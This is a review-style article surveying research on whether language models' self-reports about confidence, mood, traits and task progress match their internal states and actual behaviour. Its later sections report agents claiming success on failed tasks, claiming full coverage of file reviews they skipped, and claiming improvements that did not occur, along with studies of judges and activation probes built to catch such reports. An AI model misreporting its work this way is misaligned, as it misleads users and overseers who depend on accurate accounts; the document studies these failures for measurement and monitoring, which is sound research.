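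Their prompt contains a trivia question and the model's own short answer, followed by a request for a confidence class such as "almost certain", without any written reasoning. The model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the request, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer ends and retrieve the result later. The line break just after the answer helps to separate these possibilities, because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, and the request for a rating comes later.

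The researchers found directions in the activations that separated high from low confidence and steered along them. Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, but steering one token later had no effect. At the last token before the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. When the researchers copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying between two high-confidence trials did not lower the rating in the same way, so the copied activations carried information about confidence and not just the content of another answer.

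Blocking attention led to the same conclusion. Preventing the last token before the rating from attending to the question or the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%, but this effect appeared only with a very short prompt. With the longer prompt, the information probably also travelled through the tokens in between.

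Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, and does not simply convert the probability of the answer's tokens into a confidence rating. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38.0%. However, the stated ratings were no better at identifying errors than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The ratings had a calibration error of 0.12.

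This is some of the best evidence that an ordinary self-report, about a state nobody induced, is grounded. It doesn't establish privileged access, because another model could read the same question and answer and judge how well they fit. The answers were also only a few tokens long. The line break played a similar role in mathematics and multiple-choice questions and in two other models. But in the model that reasons at length before answering, the information was spread over the reasoning, and disrupting the line break alone had little effect. An agent's confidence in an hour of work may depend on something quite different.

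### Confidence in agents

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports calibration and discrimination for 15 agents on two benchmarks, GAIA (open-ended questions that often require web research) and τ-bench (customer-service tasks). The models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has moved in different directions on the two benchmarks and has sometimes got worse.

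The agent that completed the most tasks (80.0%) had an AUROC of only 0.54, so its confidence barely separated the tasks it would complete from those it would fail. The highest AUROC was 0.75, for an agent that completed 74.6% of tasks, and an agent that completed just 46.7% reached 0.68. An agent's skill at the tasks seems largely separate from its ability to tell which ones went wrong.

Some of the improvement in calibration may not reflect any change in how agents rate themselves. An agent that always reported 80% confidence would become perfectly calibrated if its success rate rose from 20% to 80%. The figures are compatible with this explanation. The three least accurate agents have calibration scores of 0.36 to 0.56 (higher is better), and the three most accurate have scores of 0.80 to 0.85. But the two groups' AUROCs overlap, at 0.54 to 0.59 and 0.54 to 0.66.

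Calibrated confidence ratings help an operator estimate how many of 1,000 jobs will fail, but an operator with time to check only 50 of them needs ratings that discriminate between likely failures and likely successes. The most accurate agent's ratings discriminate very little. Some benchmark tasks also have wrong answer keys, which introduces errors into these measurements. When the Princeton team removed tasks with grading errors, the scores for predicting failure rose for nearly all agents.

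### Building a yardstick for mood

Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* whether models' ratings of their own mood match their activations. They later revised the paper as *Don't Ask*, with more models and conversations and a nearly opposite conclusion. The revision covers Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion, and Qwen 2.5 7B. It examines four states: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive).

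To build the wellbeing probe, the researchers had each model answer 20 ordinary questions, such as what photosynthesis is, under two system prompts, one telling it to be happy and the other telling it to be sad. The probe is the direction v that separates the two sets of activations. A text's score is the average of h · v over its tokens, where h is a token's activation. The researchers chose the layer where the probe best separated short cheerful test sentences, such as "I feel light and excited about today", from gloomy ones.

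A probe like this needs its own validation. In one test, the researchers steered each model towards either end of a state and asked another language model to judge which of two replies sounded happier, more focused and so on. The judge chose the right reply in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and state, with a median of 82%. In a second test, they asked the models to respond, for example, "in the happiest way possible" or in the opposite way, then removed the instruction and scored the replies. The scores differed in the expected direction for all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was statistically significant in 31.

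These tests show that the probes respond to happy and sad replies, but a probe that detected only the tone of the writing would pass them too. The system prompt for sadness said that sadness "should show mostly in phrasing and cadence". Martorell and Bianchi also cite work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that emotion probes track the emotions of any character in a text, not only the model's. A mismatch between a rating and the probe could therefore mean that the rating is poor, or that the probe measures style while the rating responds to something else.

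### Asking for a rating moves the probe

Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After each reply, the researchers took a copy of the conversation, added a question asking for a rating from 0 to 9, and calculated the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities:

rating = Σ i × P(i), for i = 0 to 9

The rating questions never entered the original conversation, so the model did not see its earlier ratings. The average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, contains more information than the single digit a user would see. In the earlier version of the study, for example, Llama 3.2 3B's most probable digit when rating its focus was the same in all 40 conversations from the fourth turn on. Stated confidence has a similar problem, because models tend to give high numbers and multiples of five.

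The researchers then read the probe at several points. One reading covered the model's last reply, before the question. Another came after the question, at the token just before the rating. For comparison, they took a third at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, which had continued without the question. The difference between the last two readings shows how far the question moved the probe:

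shift = (mean after the question − mean without it) / standard deviation without it

The median shift was 3.1 standard deviations. Psychologists call this kind of effect, in which measuring something changes it, reactivity. Asking people to report an emotion can also change their physiological response to it.

| Average over eight models | Shift after the mood question (SD) | Shift after a question about length (SD) | Link between rating and probe before the question | Link after the question |
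|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −2.81 | −2.85 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | −5.27 | −5.23 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | −1.10 | −1.44 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +2.96 | +2.74 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The last two columns give the change in the rating, in standard deviations, associated with a one standard deviation change in the probe. Before the question, this link was close to zero for every state except wellbeing. Among the combinations of model and state with a significant positive link, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings before the question (13 combinations) and 13.6% after it (19 combinations). Across all 32 combinations, it explained 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after it.

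A question about length shifted the probe scores about as much as a question about mood, so the shift can't come from the subject of the question. It may come from the answer format. The "bored" replies came from a prompt with an instruction to keep them minimal, and the "interested" replies from one with an instruction to elaborate. A model about to output a single digit might therefore score as bored just because its answer is short. The shift of more than 5 standard deviations in interest doesn't show that the question made the models bored in any sense beyond being about to give a short answer.

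The closer link between the probe and the rating after the question is also ambiguous, because the activations at that token determine which digit the network produces. If the probe picks up some of the network's preparation to answer, it will match the rating without measuring a separate mood that the rating describes.

Comparing the ratings with probe readings taken before the question may be unfair, because the models were asked how they felt now, not how they felt while writing their last reply. When the researchers asked about the last reply instead, the link with the earlier probe reading rose by at most 0.05 and never exceeded 0.11. The two measures also moved in opposite directions during a conversation. From the first turn to the tenth, the wellbeing rating rose by an average of 0.70 points, while the probe moved 0.63 standard deviations towards "sad". Interest and focus showed the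 same pattern.

Asking for a rating does not always change the state being rated. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence forms before anyone asks for it. Martorell and Bianchi also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that asking for confidence alongside a multiple-choice question barely changed the answer probabilities of instruction-tuned models.

### A focus rating that follows the wellbeing probe

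Even after the question, a model's rating was often linked most strongly to another state's probe. If the wellbeing rating measures wellbeing, it should match the wellbeing probe better than the probes for interest, focus and impulsivity. The rated state's own probe had the strongest link in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and assigning the probes to the states at random would give 8 on average. In Llama 3B, the focus rating had a link of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

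Overlap between the probes seems to explain little of why a rating that tracks one probe also tracks its neighbours. Similarity between probes accounted for only 3% to 11% of the variation in these cross-links, depending on how the researchers measured it. The ratings seem to share something that the probes don't. Wellbeing and focus ratings correlated at 0.42, while the two probes correlated at −0.05 before the question and 0.16 after it. The ratings may reflect a general assessment of how well the conversation is going, whichever positive quality the question names.

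The researchers also had the models rate the user, and rate "the assistant" in the third person. A model's rating of its own wellbeing correlated at 0.39 with its rating of the assistant and 0.27 with its rating of the user. For focus, the correlation was higher with the user (0.38) than with the assistant (0.31). Ferrara similarly found that a steered Llama model named pain about as often in a stranger's neutral text as in itself. A rating that describes the user almost as well as the model is weak evidence about the model in particular.

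### Why a grounded rating can still be a poor measurement

Although these links are weak, steering shows that the ratings are related to the activations that the probes read. The researchers steered along each probe's direction throughout the conversation, the question and the answer. Ratings moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. From the negative to the positive setting, ratings changed by an average of 2.1 points for wellbeing and about 1 point for each of the other states.

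Most of the ratings are therefore grounded, but steering changes a model's state far more than ordinary conversation does. Suppose each standard deviation in a model's mood adds 0.2 points to its rating, and unrelated influences, such as the topic, vary the rating with a standard deviation of 1 point. Steering the mood by 10 standard deviations would move the rating by 2 points, an obvious causal effect. In ordinary conversations, though, mood would explain only 0.2² / (0.2² + 1²), or about 4%, of the variation in ratings.

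The timing of the steering matters as well. In Llama 3B, the researchers steered only some parts of the text:

| Change in the rating (points) | Steering everything | Only before the question | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering only the model's last reply moved the probe's score for that reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations, but changed the later rating by no more than 0.05 points. The rating depends almost entirely on the model's activations while it reads the rating question and answers it.

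A mood rating can respond to an agent's state at the moment of answering and still be little evidence of the state a user wanted to know about, such as the agent's condition while it was working. Asking for the rating may change the state, much as a cold thermometer cools a thimble of warm water. Warmer water still gives a higher reading, but the reading mostly reflects the temperature after the thermometer has cooled the water.

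Some of the steering effect may not be specific to mood either. The researchers steered two models along 20 random directions of the same size. In Llama 3B, the probe's direction changed the rating more than any random one for three of the four states. In Llama 1B, it did so only for wellbeing, and all 20 random directions changed the focus rating more than the focus probe's direction did.

### How the conclusion changed

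The earlier version of the paper presented numeric self-reports as a workable way to track a model's emotional states. It used Llama 3.2 3B as the main model, with 40 conversations, and compared ratings with the probe reading from before the question. Rank correlations ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. In Llama 3.1 8B, probe readings explained about 90% of the variation in ratings for wellbeing and 93% for interest.

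The revised version has 100 conversations for each of eight models and tests all four states in every model. It adds the readings after the question, the questions about other subjects and the comparison between probes. It also adjusts for trends over the turns of a conversation, because two measures can appear related just because both drift. For Llama 3B, the link between the ratings and the probe before the question is now 0.01 to 0.06 across all four states. For the 8B model's interest rating, the link with the probe is 0.11 before the question and 0.88 after it.

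The adjustment for drift is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. The earlier version also reported correlations across conversations at the first turn alone, where drift has no effect, and these ranged from 0.26 to 0.65. The comparable average in the revised version is 0.13. New conversations or changes to the probes may account for the rest, although the probes for Llama 3B separate the test sentences about as well in both versions. The revised results deserve more weight because they cover more models and include controls that the first version lacked. But the large change between versions shows that the finding is sensitive to choices whose effects nobody has yet isolated.

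The evidence also comes from one question format and from fairly small models, which the researchers compressed to 4 bits per weight to run on ordinary workstations. Larger models did not have a stronger link before the question in either the Llama or the Gemma family, but they showed a smaller shift after it, so the disturbance might be weaker in the most capable models.

Anthropic has compared ratings with probes in two much larger models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Martorell and Bianchi, the June 2026 system card, the safety report published with those models, showed at most a moderate correlation between the models' ratings of their own sentiment and Anthropic's emotion probes. Anthropic took the probe readings after asking for the ratings. If these models react to questions as the smaller ones do, even a moderate correlation would be weak evidence about their state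 before they were asked.

### Do questionnaire answers predict behaviour?

Researchers can check a model's questionnaire answers against what it then does, which avoids relying on the unreliable probe. Questionnaires mostly ask about lasting tendencies rather than momentary states, but inaccurate self-description could affect reports of both. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models give coherent personality profiles that do not predict their choices in behavioural tasks.

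Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that the questionnaire was partly to blame. Such studies mostly use the Big Five, a set of broad traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism, that rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above 0.20 even in people. The researchers compared these traits with questions about the exact behaviour being tested, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, stated intentions like these correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

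They gave 11 models both questionnaires, then the behavioural tasks in the same conversation. For each model, they varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt across about 54 runs and correlated the answers with the behaviour. The specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy (going along with others' wrong answers) and 0.22 for risk-taking. The strongest correlations for Big Five traits on the same tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

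On a test of implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that the more firmly a model stated its intention to categorise without bias, the more stereotyped its responses were. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a negative correlation, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. A consistently negative correlation is informative to an operator who has measured it, but one who took the model at its word would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The direction also varied between models. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

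All these results come from conversations in which the model could read its own questionnaire answers while doing the task, so the answers might have influenced the behaviour rather than revealed an existing tendency. When the researchers put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply, while those for honesty and implicit bias remained. Giving the models detailed personas made their answers more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those answers. The results from separate conversations apply to a user who questions an agent in one conversation and deploys it in another.

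The questions might also suit people better than language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with 300 items written about things that models in particular do, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging and adding details nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The study then compared the answers with the models' behaviour as judged by people, as judged by other language models, and as measured without any judge. The models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour only on verbosity.

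## Do agents report their own progress and results accurately?

An agent's report on its task is the easiest self-report to check, because the task leaves a record outside the model. If an airline's AI agent tells a customer it has cancelled a booking, the airline's database shows whether the booking still exists. By contrast, checking a report of mood requires fitting a probe first, and checking reports of confidence requires collecting hundreds of answers. An experimenter can also read the database before seeing the agent's report, so confident wording can't influence the verdict.

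A record of what happened shows whether an agent's report is false, but not why. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a booking was cancelled when the cancellation had failed, either because it never received the error message or because it received the message and ignored it.

### Four tags and a replayed conversation

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether agents can report how far a task has got while they are still working on it. They used τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent calls tools and talks to a customer simulated by another model. They left the tasks unchanged but told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

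- NEEDS_INFO, while it is still gathering information
- READY, when it is about to act and nothing has changed yet
- POST_OBS, when something has changed but the task is not done
- COMPLETED, when nothing remains to be done

The researchers determined the correct tag for a message by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. They looked at the agent's tag only afterward. The environment's state doesn't show whether an agent is gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either of the first two tags before the first change.

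Of the eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks, seven gave a tag at least 93% of the times one was due, and the other four did so at most 10% of the time. Among the models that did report, accuracy depended heavily on the stage of the task.

| Correct tags, telecom tasks | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
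| GPT-5.6 Sol, formatting removed | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, formatting removed | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 almost always misreported their progress in the middle of a task, mostly by understating it. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the well-formed wrong tags named a stage from before the first change, and the rest claimed completion. Most runs in which every mid-task tag was wrong involved several faults to fix. A model that has fixed one fault and is about to fix the next may output READY because the tag fits its next step, even though the instructions reserve it for when nothing has changed. Wang and colleagues caution that the errors don't show that the model's internal representation of the task is out of date.

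GPT-6 Astra scored 0% at every stage under the original rules because it wrapped every reply in JSON, a format for structured data, and the program that reads the tags rejected it. The table shows its scores after the researchers removed the wrapper. Almost all of its errors were then failures to report completion. Of these 70 failures, 18 occurred after it had handed the customer over to a human colleague, which the benchmark counts as completing the task, and 42 occurred when the customer had not yet written anything that suggested the problem was solved. In the telecom tasks, the customer can check the phone independently, so waiting for confirmation could be sensible. However, the researchers used keywords to identify messages suggesting the problem was solved, and they don't claim that caution caused the errors.

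A tag can be good evidence even if the agent scores low at one stage. Astra never reported COMPLETED at any of 726 mid-task checkpoints, so the tag strongly suggests that the task is done, although its absence means little. GPT-5.5 reported COMPLETED at 87% of the finished checkpoints but also, judging by the figures above, at roughly 8% to 16% of mid-task ones. It was therefore only about 5 to 10 times as likely to report COMPLETED at a finished checkpoint as at a mid-task one. Astra's likelihood ratio would be above 100 if the checkpoints were independent, but they aren't fully independent because many come from the same conversation.

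### Missing, malformed and wrong reports

An experimenter can't choose when a report is due in a natural conversation, so Wang and colleagues built a second test, StageIF, from 12 scripted scenarios in scheduling and customer support. In one, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After moving the meeting, the agent should tell the user and add the tag for an unfinished task. It fails if it calls the next tool without reporting, replies without a tag, garbles the tag, or names the wrong stage.

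All seven models in the main comparison reported less accurately before the end of the task than at the end. For six of them, the difference was statistically significant and ranged from 29 to 89 points. Qwen3.5 35B, for instance, gave a correct report 98% of the time when the task was finished but at most 3% of the time at the two checkpoints around an action.

This resembles the mid-task weakness of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 on τ²-bench, but in StageIF the models mostly failed by leaving out the tag or calling a tool when they should have reported. Wrong values accounted for at most 13.6% of outcomes at any checkpoint. This matters in practice because a program can easily detect a missing report, whereas a wrong report looks just like a correct one.

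Giving the models the correct stage in the prompt hardly helped. For the six models with a significant gap, even the upper end of the estimated improvement was at most a sixth of that gap, so most of these failures can't have come from not knowing the stage. A reminder just before the reply reduced the rate of omitted tags at the two checkpoints around an action from 25.4% to 16.6%, but the models called a tool instead of reporting about as often as before.

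The models also added tags when they shouldn't have. After the task was over and the agent had reported completion, the correct reply to a user who only said thanks contained no tag, but seven of nine models added one at least 90% of the time.

Asking a model again does not reliably correct its report. When three models left the tag out of their replies, the researchers asked them separately for the stage. The models answered correctly in 98% of 2,654 requests, but the correct answer was always NEEDS_INFO, so a model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%. The researchers also asked six models again after each had wrongly reported COMPLETED, and all 820 answers repeated the error. When the earlier wrong tag was deleted from the conversation, no model answered correctly more than 0.6% of the time.

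### When the task stays the same but the report changes

A grounded report of task status should change when that status changes and otherwise stay the same. Wang and colleagues tested whether reports stay the same when a task remains unfinished but the agent's remaining work changes. After the first step succeeded, they removed the tool needed for the second step and added a note that another system would handle that step. Across nine models, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% of replies to 64.4%.

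Part of this rise came from models reporting more often. They gave a tag in 30.7% of replies before the change and 75.8% after it, perhaps because there was no longer a tool to call instead. The share of tags that claimed completion also rose, from about a fifth to 85%.

The experimenters changed two things at once, so the rise can't be attributed to the missing tool alone. In a follow-up that varied them separately, each change increased false completion claims. The instructions used COMPLETED for a finished task, but a model may have understood it as "nothing remains for me to do", which was true. The models therefore may not have believed that the second step had been done. Even so, the result shows that a change with no effect on the user's task can badly mislead someone who reads the tag as a statement about that task.

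### Letting the report decide when to stop

Many agents stop when the model's output signals that the task is finished. In a survey by Wang and colleagues, 13 of 17 widely used agent frameworks relied on such a signal, often just a reply without a tool call. OpenHands, software for running coding agents, records such a reply as "finished", although it has a separate status for an agent that is stuck.

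To measure the effect on task completion, the researchers compared two set-ups with eight models in a simulated environment. In one, the agent had to tag each reply with its current stage, and the harness ended the session if the tag claimed completion or was missing. In the other, the agent did not have to use tags, and the harness returned control to the user whenever a reply contained no tool call. Agents completed 40.8% of tasks in the first set-up and 53.8% in the second, a difference of 13 percentage points (95% interval 7.1 to 19.4).

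The experiment does not show that false progress reports lowered scores by 13 points. False completion claims ended only 1.6% of the sessions with tags, while missing tags ended 22.7%, and two models produced 110 of those 131 sessions. The agents with tags also had extra instructions to follow, which could have affected how they worked. Seven models did better without tags, by 4 to 68 points, but one did worse by 25. Because the experiment changed both the instructions and the stopping rule, a researcher would have to vary them separately to measure the effect of each.

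In a third set-up, the harness checked the environment to see whether the task was finished, and told the agent to continue if it wasn't. Agents completed 40.8% of tasks with one version of this message and 81.1% with a version that also allowed them to use default values for missing details.

### Success claims in failed tasks

A wrong tag in the middle of a task may do little harm if the final report is right. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined final reports and called it "false success" when an agent claims to have completed a task but the environment shows that the task is incomplete. In one case, an airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had been processed, but the database had no record of it.

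Advani collected 9,876 published τ²-bench runs by eight models and sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching the last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". A manual check of 200 cases agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. The rate also varied between models, from 13% of failed runs for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

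These are shares of failed runs, and most runs succeeded. False success occurred in about 6% of all runs. The study doesn't report how often successful runs end with a success claim, but if they always did, the likelihood ratio would reach its upper limit, which is about 2.2 (1 / 0.45) in the airline tasks and about 33 in telecom.

In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can check whether the phone works. That may explain why false success was so rare there, since a customer who says the fault remains gives the agent a reason not to claim success. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain of this kind in the study, it produced only 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways.

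The second benchmark, AppWorld, has coding agents carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps. When they finish, the agents write "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their prose. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished. Agents with the other two designs wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The rate was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%.

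A common way to monitor agents is to have a second language model read the transcript. Advani tested five such judges with various instructions, some of which stated exactly what the task required. None reached an AUROC above 0.65 on τ²-bench. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. Among failed runs, they rated those in which the agent admitted the problem as more likely to have failed than those in which it claimed success.

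A simple classifier based on word counts did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. When it flagged a tenth of all runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the flagged runs were false alarms, and the AUROC dropped to about 0.69 when the classifier was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It recognises text that tends to accompany false success in one domain, but doesn't check whether the agent completed the task, such as issuing a refund.

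### Reviews that skipped files

Some of an agent's claims are about what it did rather than whether it succeeded. An agent can produce a useful security review after reading half the files, but the user still needs to know that it didn't read the other half. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five file-review tasks, such as auditing a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and nobody had sabotaged the tools or told the agent to hide anything. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped the review.

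The researchers used the recorded tool calls to check coverage. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents it can start for part of the work). An agent could meet this very lenient standard without reading most of the file. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified what each report claimed. The researchers gave it the list of untouched files, so it didn't have to work out what the agent had done, which Advani's judges had failed to do. Of the incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed full coverage, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, 80.4% of incomplete reviews, misleading.

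The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews and disclosed the gap in the other 25. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 8 of 82, but it didn't mention the gap in 54. A test that counted only false statements would make Grok look far more reliable than a test of whether the user learned about the missing files.

Agents' claims to have reviewed every file were true at most 47% of the time. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. The 47% figure assumes they made the claim in all 366 complete reviews.

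The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. Requiring agents to use subagents improved coverage, but most reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

### An agent that claimed improvement every time

When a task has no fixed end point, an agent may have to judge whether each change has made things better. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a website to increase signups. After each edit, a simulator calculated the number of signups from properties of the site, such as text length and the number of signup steps. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach.

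The agent claimed that its change was an improvement in all 54 cycles. In 30 of them, or 56%, signups stayed the same or fell. The likelihood ratio of its claim is therefore 1:

P(claim | improved) / P(claim | not improved) = (24 / 24) / (30 / 30) = 1

An observer who knew these overall figures would give each change a 44% chance of having helped, both before and after reading the claim.

Accepting every claim also damaged the site. In one run, the agent's first three edits raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added customer quotes and other features that marketing guides often recommend, and signups fell to 91. Runs that relied on the agent's verdict peaked at 95 signups on average and ended at 76.7. When the program kept only changes the simulator had confirmed, runs ended at 113 on average.

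A separate, stronger model did somewhat better as a judge. It read the files and the changes but not the signup figures, and accepted 63% of real improvements and 40% of the other changes. Park and Choi then tested it as a judge on a task whose requirements were visible in the files, such as including an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model made no errors on that task, but the agent itself still accepted every change, half of which achieved nothing.

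The agent's claims about signups were forecasts rather than false reports of something it knew, because it had no way to measure a change's effect before claiming the change would help. The study is also a small pilot with one agent model, three runs of six cycles for each arrangement, and a simulator whose rules the researchers wrote, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other agents.

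The environment's record can also be a poor standard. It protects against an agent's persuasive wording, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator counted more signups and treated the change as an improvement. The judge had objected that this would only add unverified accounts, and a real company might well have agreed. Similarly, an audit found that an early scoring rule used by Wang and colleagues counted 20 tasks that required a hand-off to a human as complete from the first message.

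### Detecting unfaithful reports from activations

Many deployments have no record that settles whether the task is done, so a monitor would have to rely on the agent itself. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to use the agent's activations to detect false completion reports. They call a report unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, but the recorded steps don't support this. For example, when an agent can't open a file and guesses its contents, its report is unfaithful if it presents the guess as the result, but not if it tells the user what the agent did.

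The probe uses the activations h at one layer, recorded just before the model writes its output for a step. It joins the activations from the first step, a weighted average of the last few steps, and those from the final step T into one long vector z, and calculates a risk score:

z = [h₁ ; average of recent steps ; h_T]

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that unfaithful runs score high. The same formula can score every step during a task, using the current step in place of the final one. On average, unfaithful runs already scored higher before the agent wrote its report.

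Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe on 3,210 runs by Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, of which 940 were unfaithful. On tasks held out from training, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 and an F1 score of 0.79 to 0.80. F1 combines the share of flagged runs that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful runs that were flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best language-model judges, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, read the report and some or all of the recorded steps. They had an AUROC of about 0.84 and an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.77, though a more recent judge might do better.

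The probe also worked on prompts unlike those it was trained on. The researchers used three prompts: one urged the agent not to give up, one was neutral and one asked for honesty. They left each out of training in turn, and the probe's AUROC on the missing prompt was between 0.90 and 0.93, though its F1 score fell to 0.70 in the hardest case. They report that the probe can adapt to new kinds of task with a limited number of labelled examples, so an operator would probably need to label some runs from their own tasks.

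The probe may be detecting failing tools rather than unfaithful reports. All the unfaithful runs came from tasks that the researchers had made impossible, for example by breaking a file reader, while all the real completions came from tasks with working tools. A probe that only recognised failing tools would therefore classify many of the runs correctly. It would also wrongly flag agents that admitted failure on the impossible tasks, but the headline scores pool these runs with the real completions, so they don't show how often the probe made this mistake.

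The first step's contribution raises a similar doubt. Without the activations from that step, the F1 score fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, even though the agent had only read the task by then. Xu and colleagues suggest that these activations encode what the task requires. They may also indicate which tasks tend to end in a false report, and an observer with only the task description might be able to predict some of that too.

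The researchers also used the risk score to correct reports. When the score exceeded 0.5, the harness prompted the agent to review whether the recorded steps supported its claims. With the neutral prompt, this reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of unfaithful reports from 73.6% to 16.4%. Asking for honesty from the start, without the probe, reduced the rate to 33.1%, and combining the two reduced it to 9.8%. None of the comparison prompts required a review in every run, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the probe rather than the review itself.

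### Ignorance, careless summary and deception

A false report can have at least three causes. The agent may lack the information that would contradict it. The agent may have that information in its context but write a summary that doesn't reflect it. The third cause, and the only one that is deception, is that the agent produces the false report because of its effect on the reader, such as winning approval for a finished job.

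Researchers can often identify ignorance by checking what the agent had access to. Park and Choi's agent couldn't see the signup figures, so ignorance is enough to explain its errors. But in the file reviews, the tool calls were usually in the agent's context, so it could have checked its claim against them. When an agent uses subagents, it may see only what they claim to have read. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on such claims without verifying them.

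It is much harder to separate carelessness from deception, and none of these studies does it. Smyth and colleagues designed their measure to require no judgment about intent. Xu and colleagues likewise avoid the word "deception" because the recorded steps can't establish intent. Their correction results show that the models could often report accurately when told to review the evidence, so many of the false reports were not due to missing information. But the instruction could have worked either by making a careless agent look again or by showing a deceptive one that someone was checking.

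Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued in its written reasoning that an action should have succeeded, then claimed success without checking. This looks more like carelessness than an attempt to mislead, but the reasoning can't confirm that, because it is also the model's own account of its work and may be inaccurate.

A better test would keep the task, the tools and the agent's record the same and vary only what an agent could achieve with a false report, for example by telling some agents that the reader will check the database. If false claims became rarer, the warning might simply have made the agents more careful. To rule this out, the experimenter could give other agents an equally strong reason for care that was unrelated to being caught.

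## Are status signals computed from operating data more reliable?

Status signals computed by ordinary software, such as a count of failed tool calls, avoid several problems with self-reports. The model can't leave them out or fill them with a plausible guess, and computing them doesn't disturb the model's activations, whereas asking the model about its mood can. But a status line often pairs the count with a word such as "overwhelmed", which implies more than counting can show.

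### Regulation without deliberation

Designers often take the words for status signals from the body. When someone climbs stairs, the autonomic nervous system automatically raises their heart rate. Interoception is the sensing of conditions inside the body, such as heartbeat, hunger or temperature. Some of this sensing only serves automatic regulation, and some reaches awareness, so the person can say they are out of breath.

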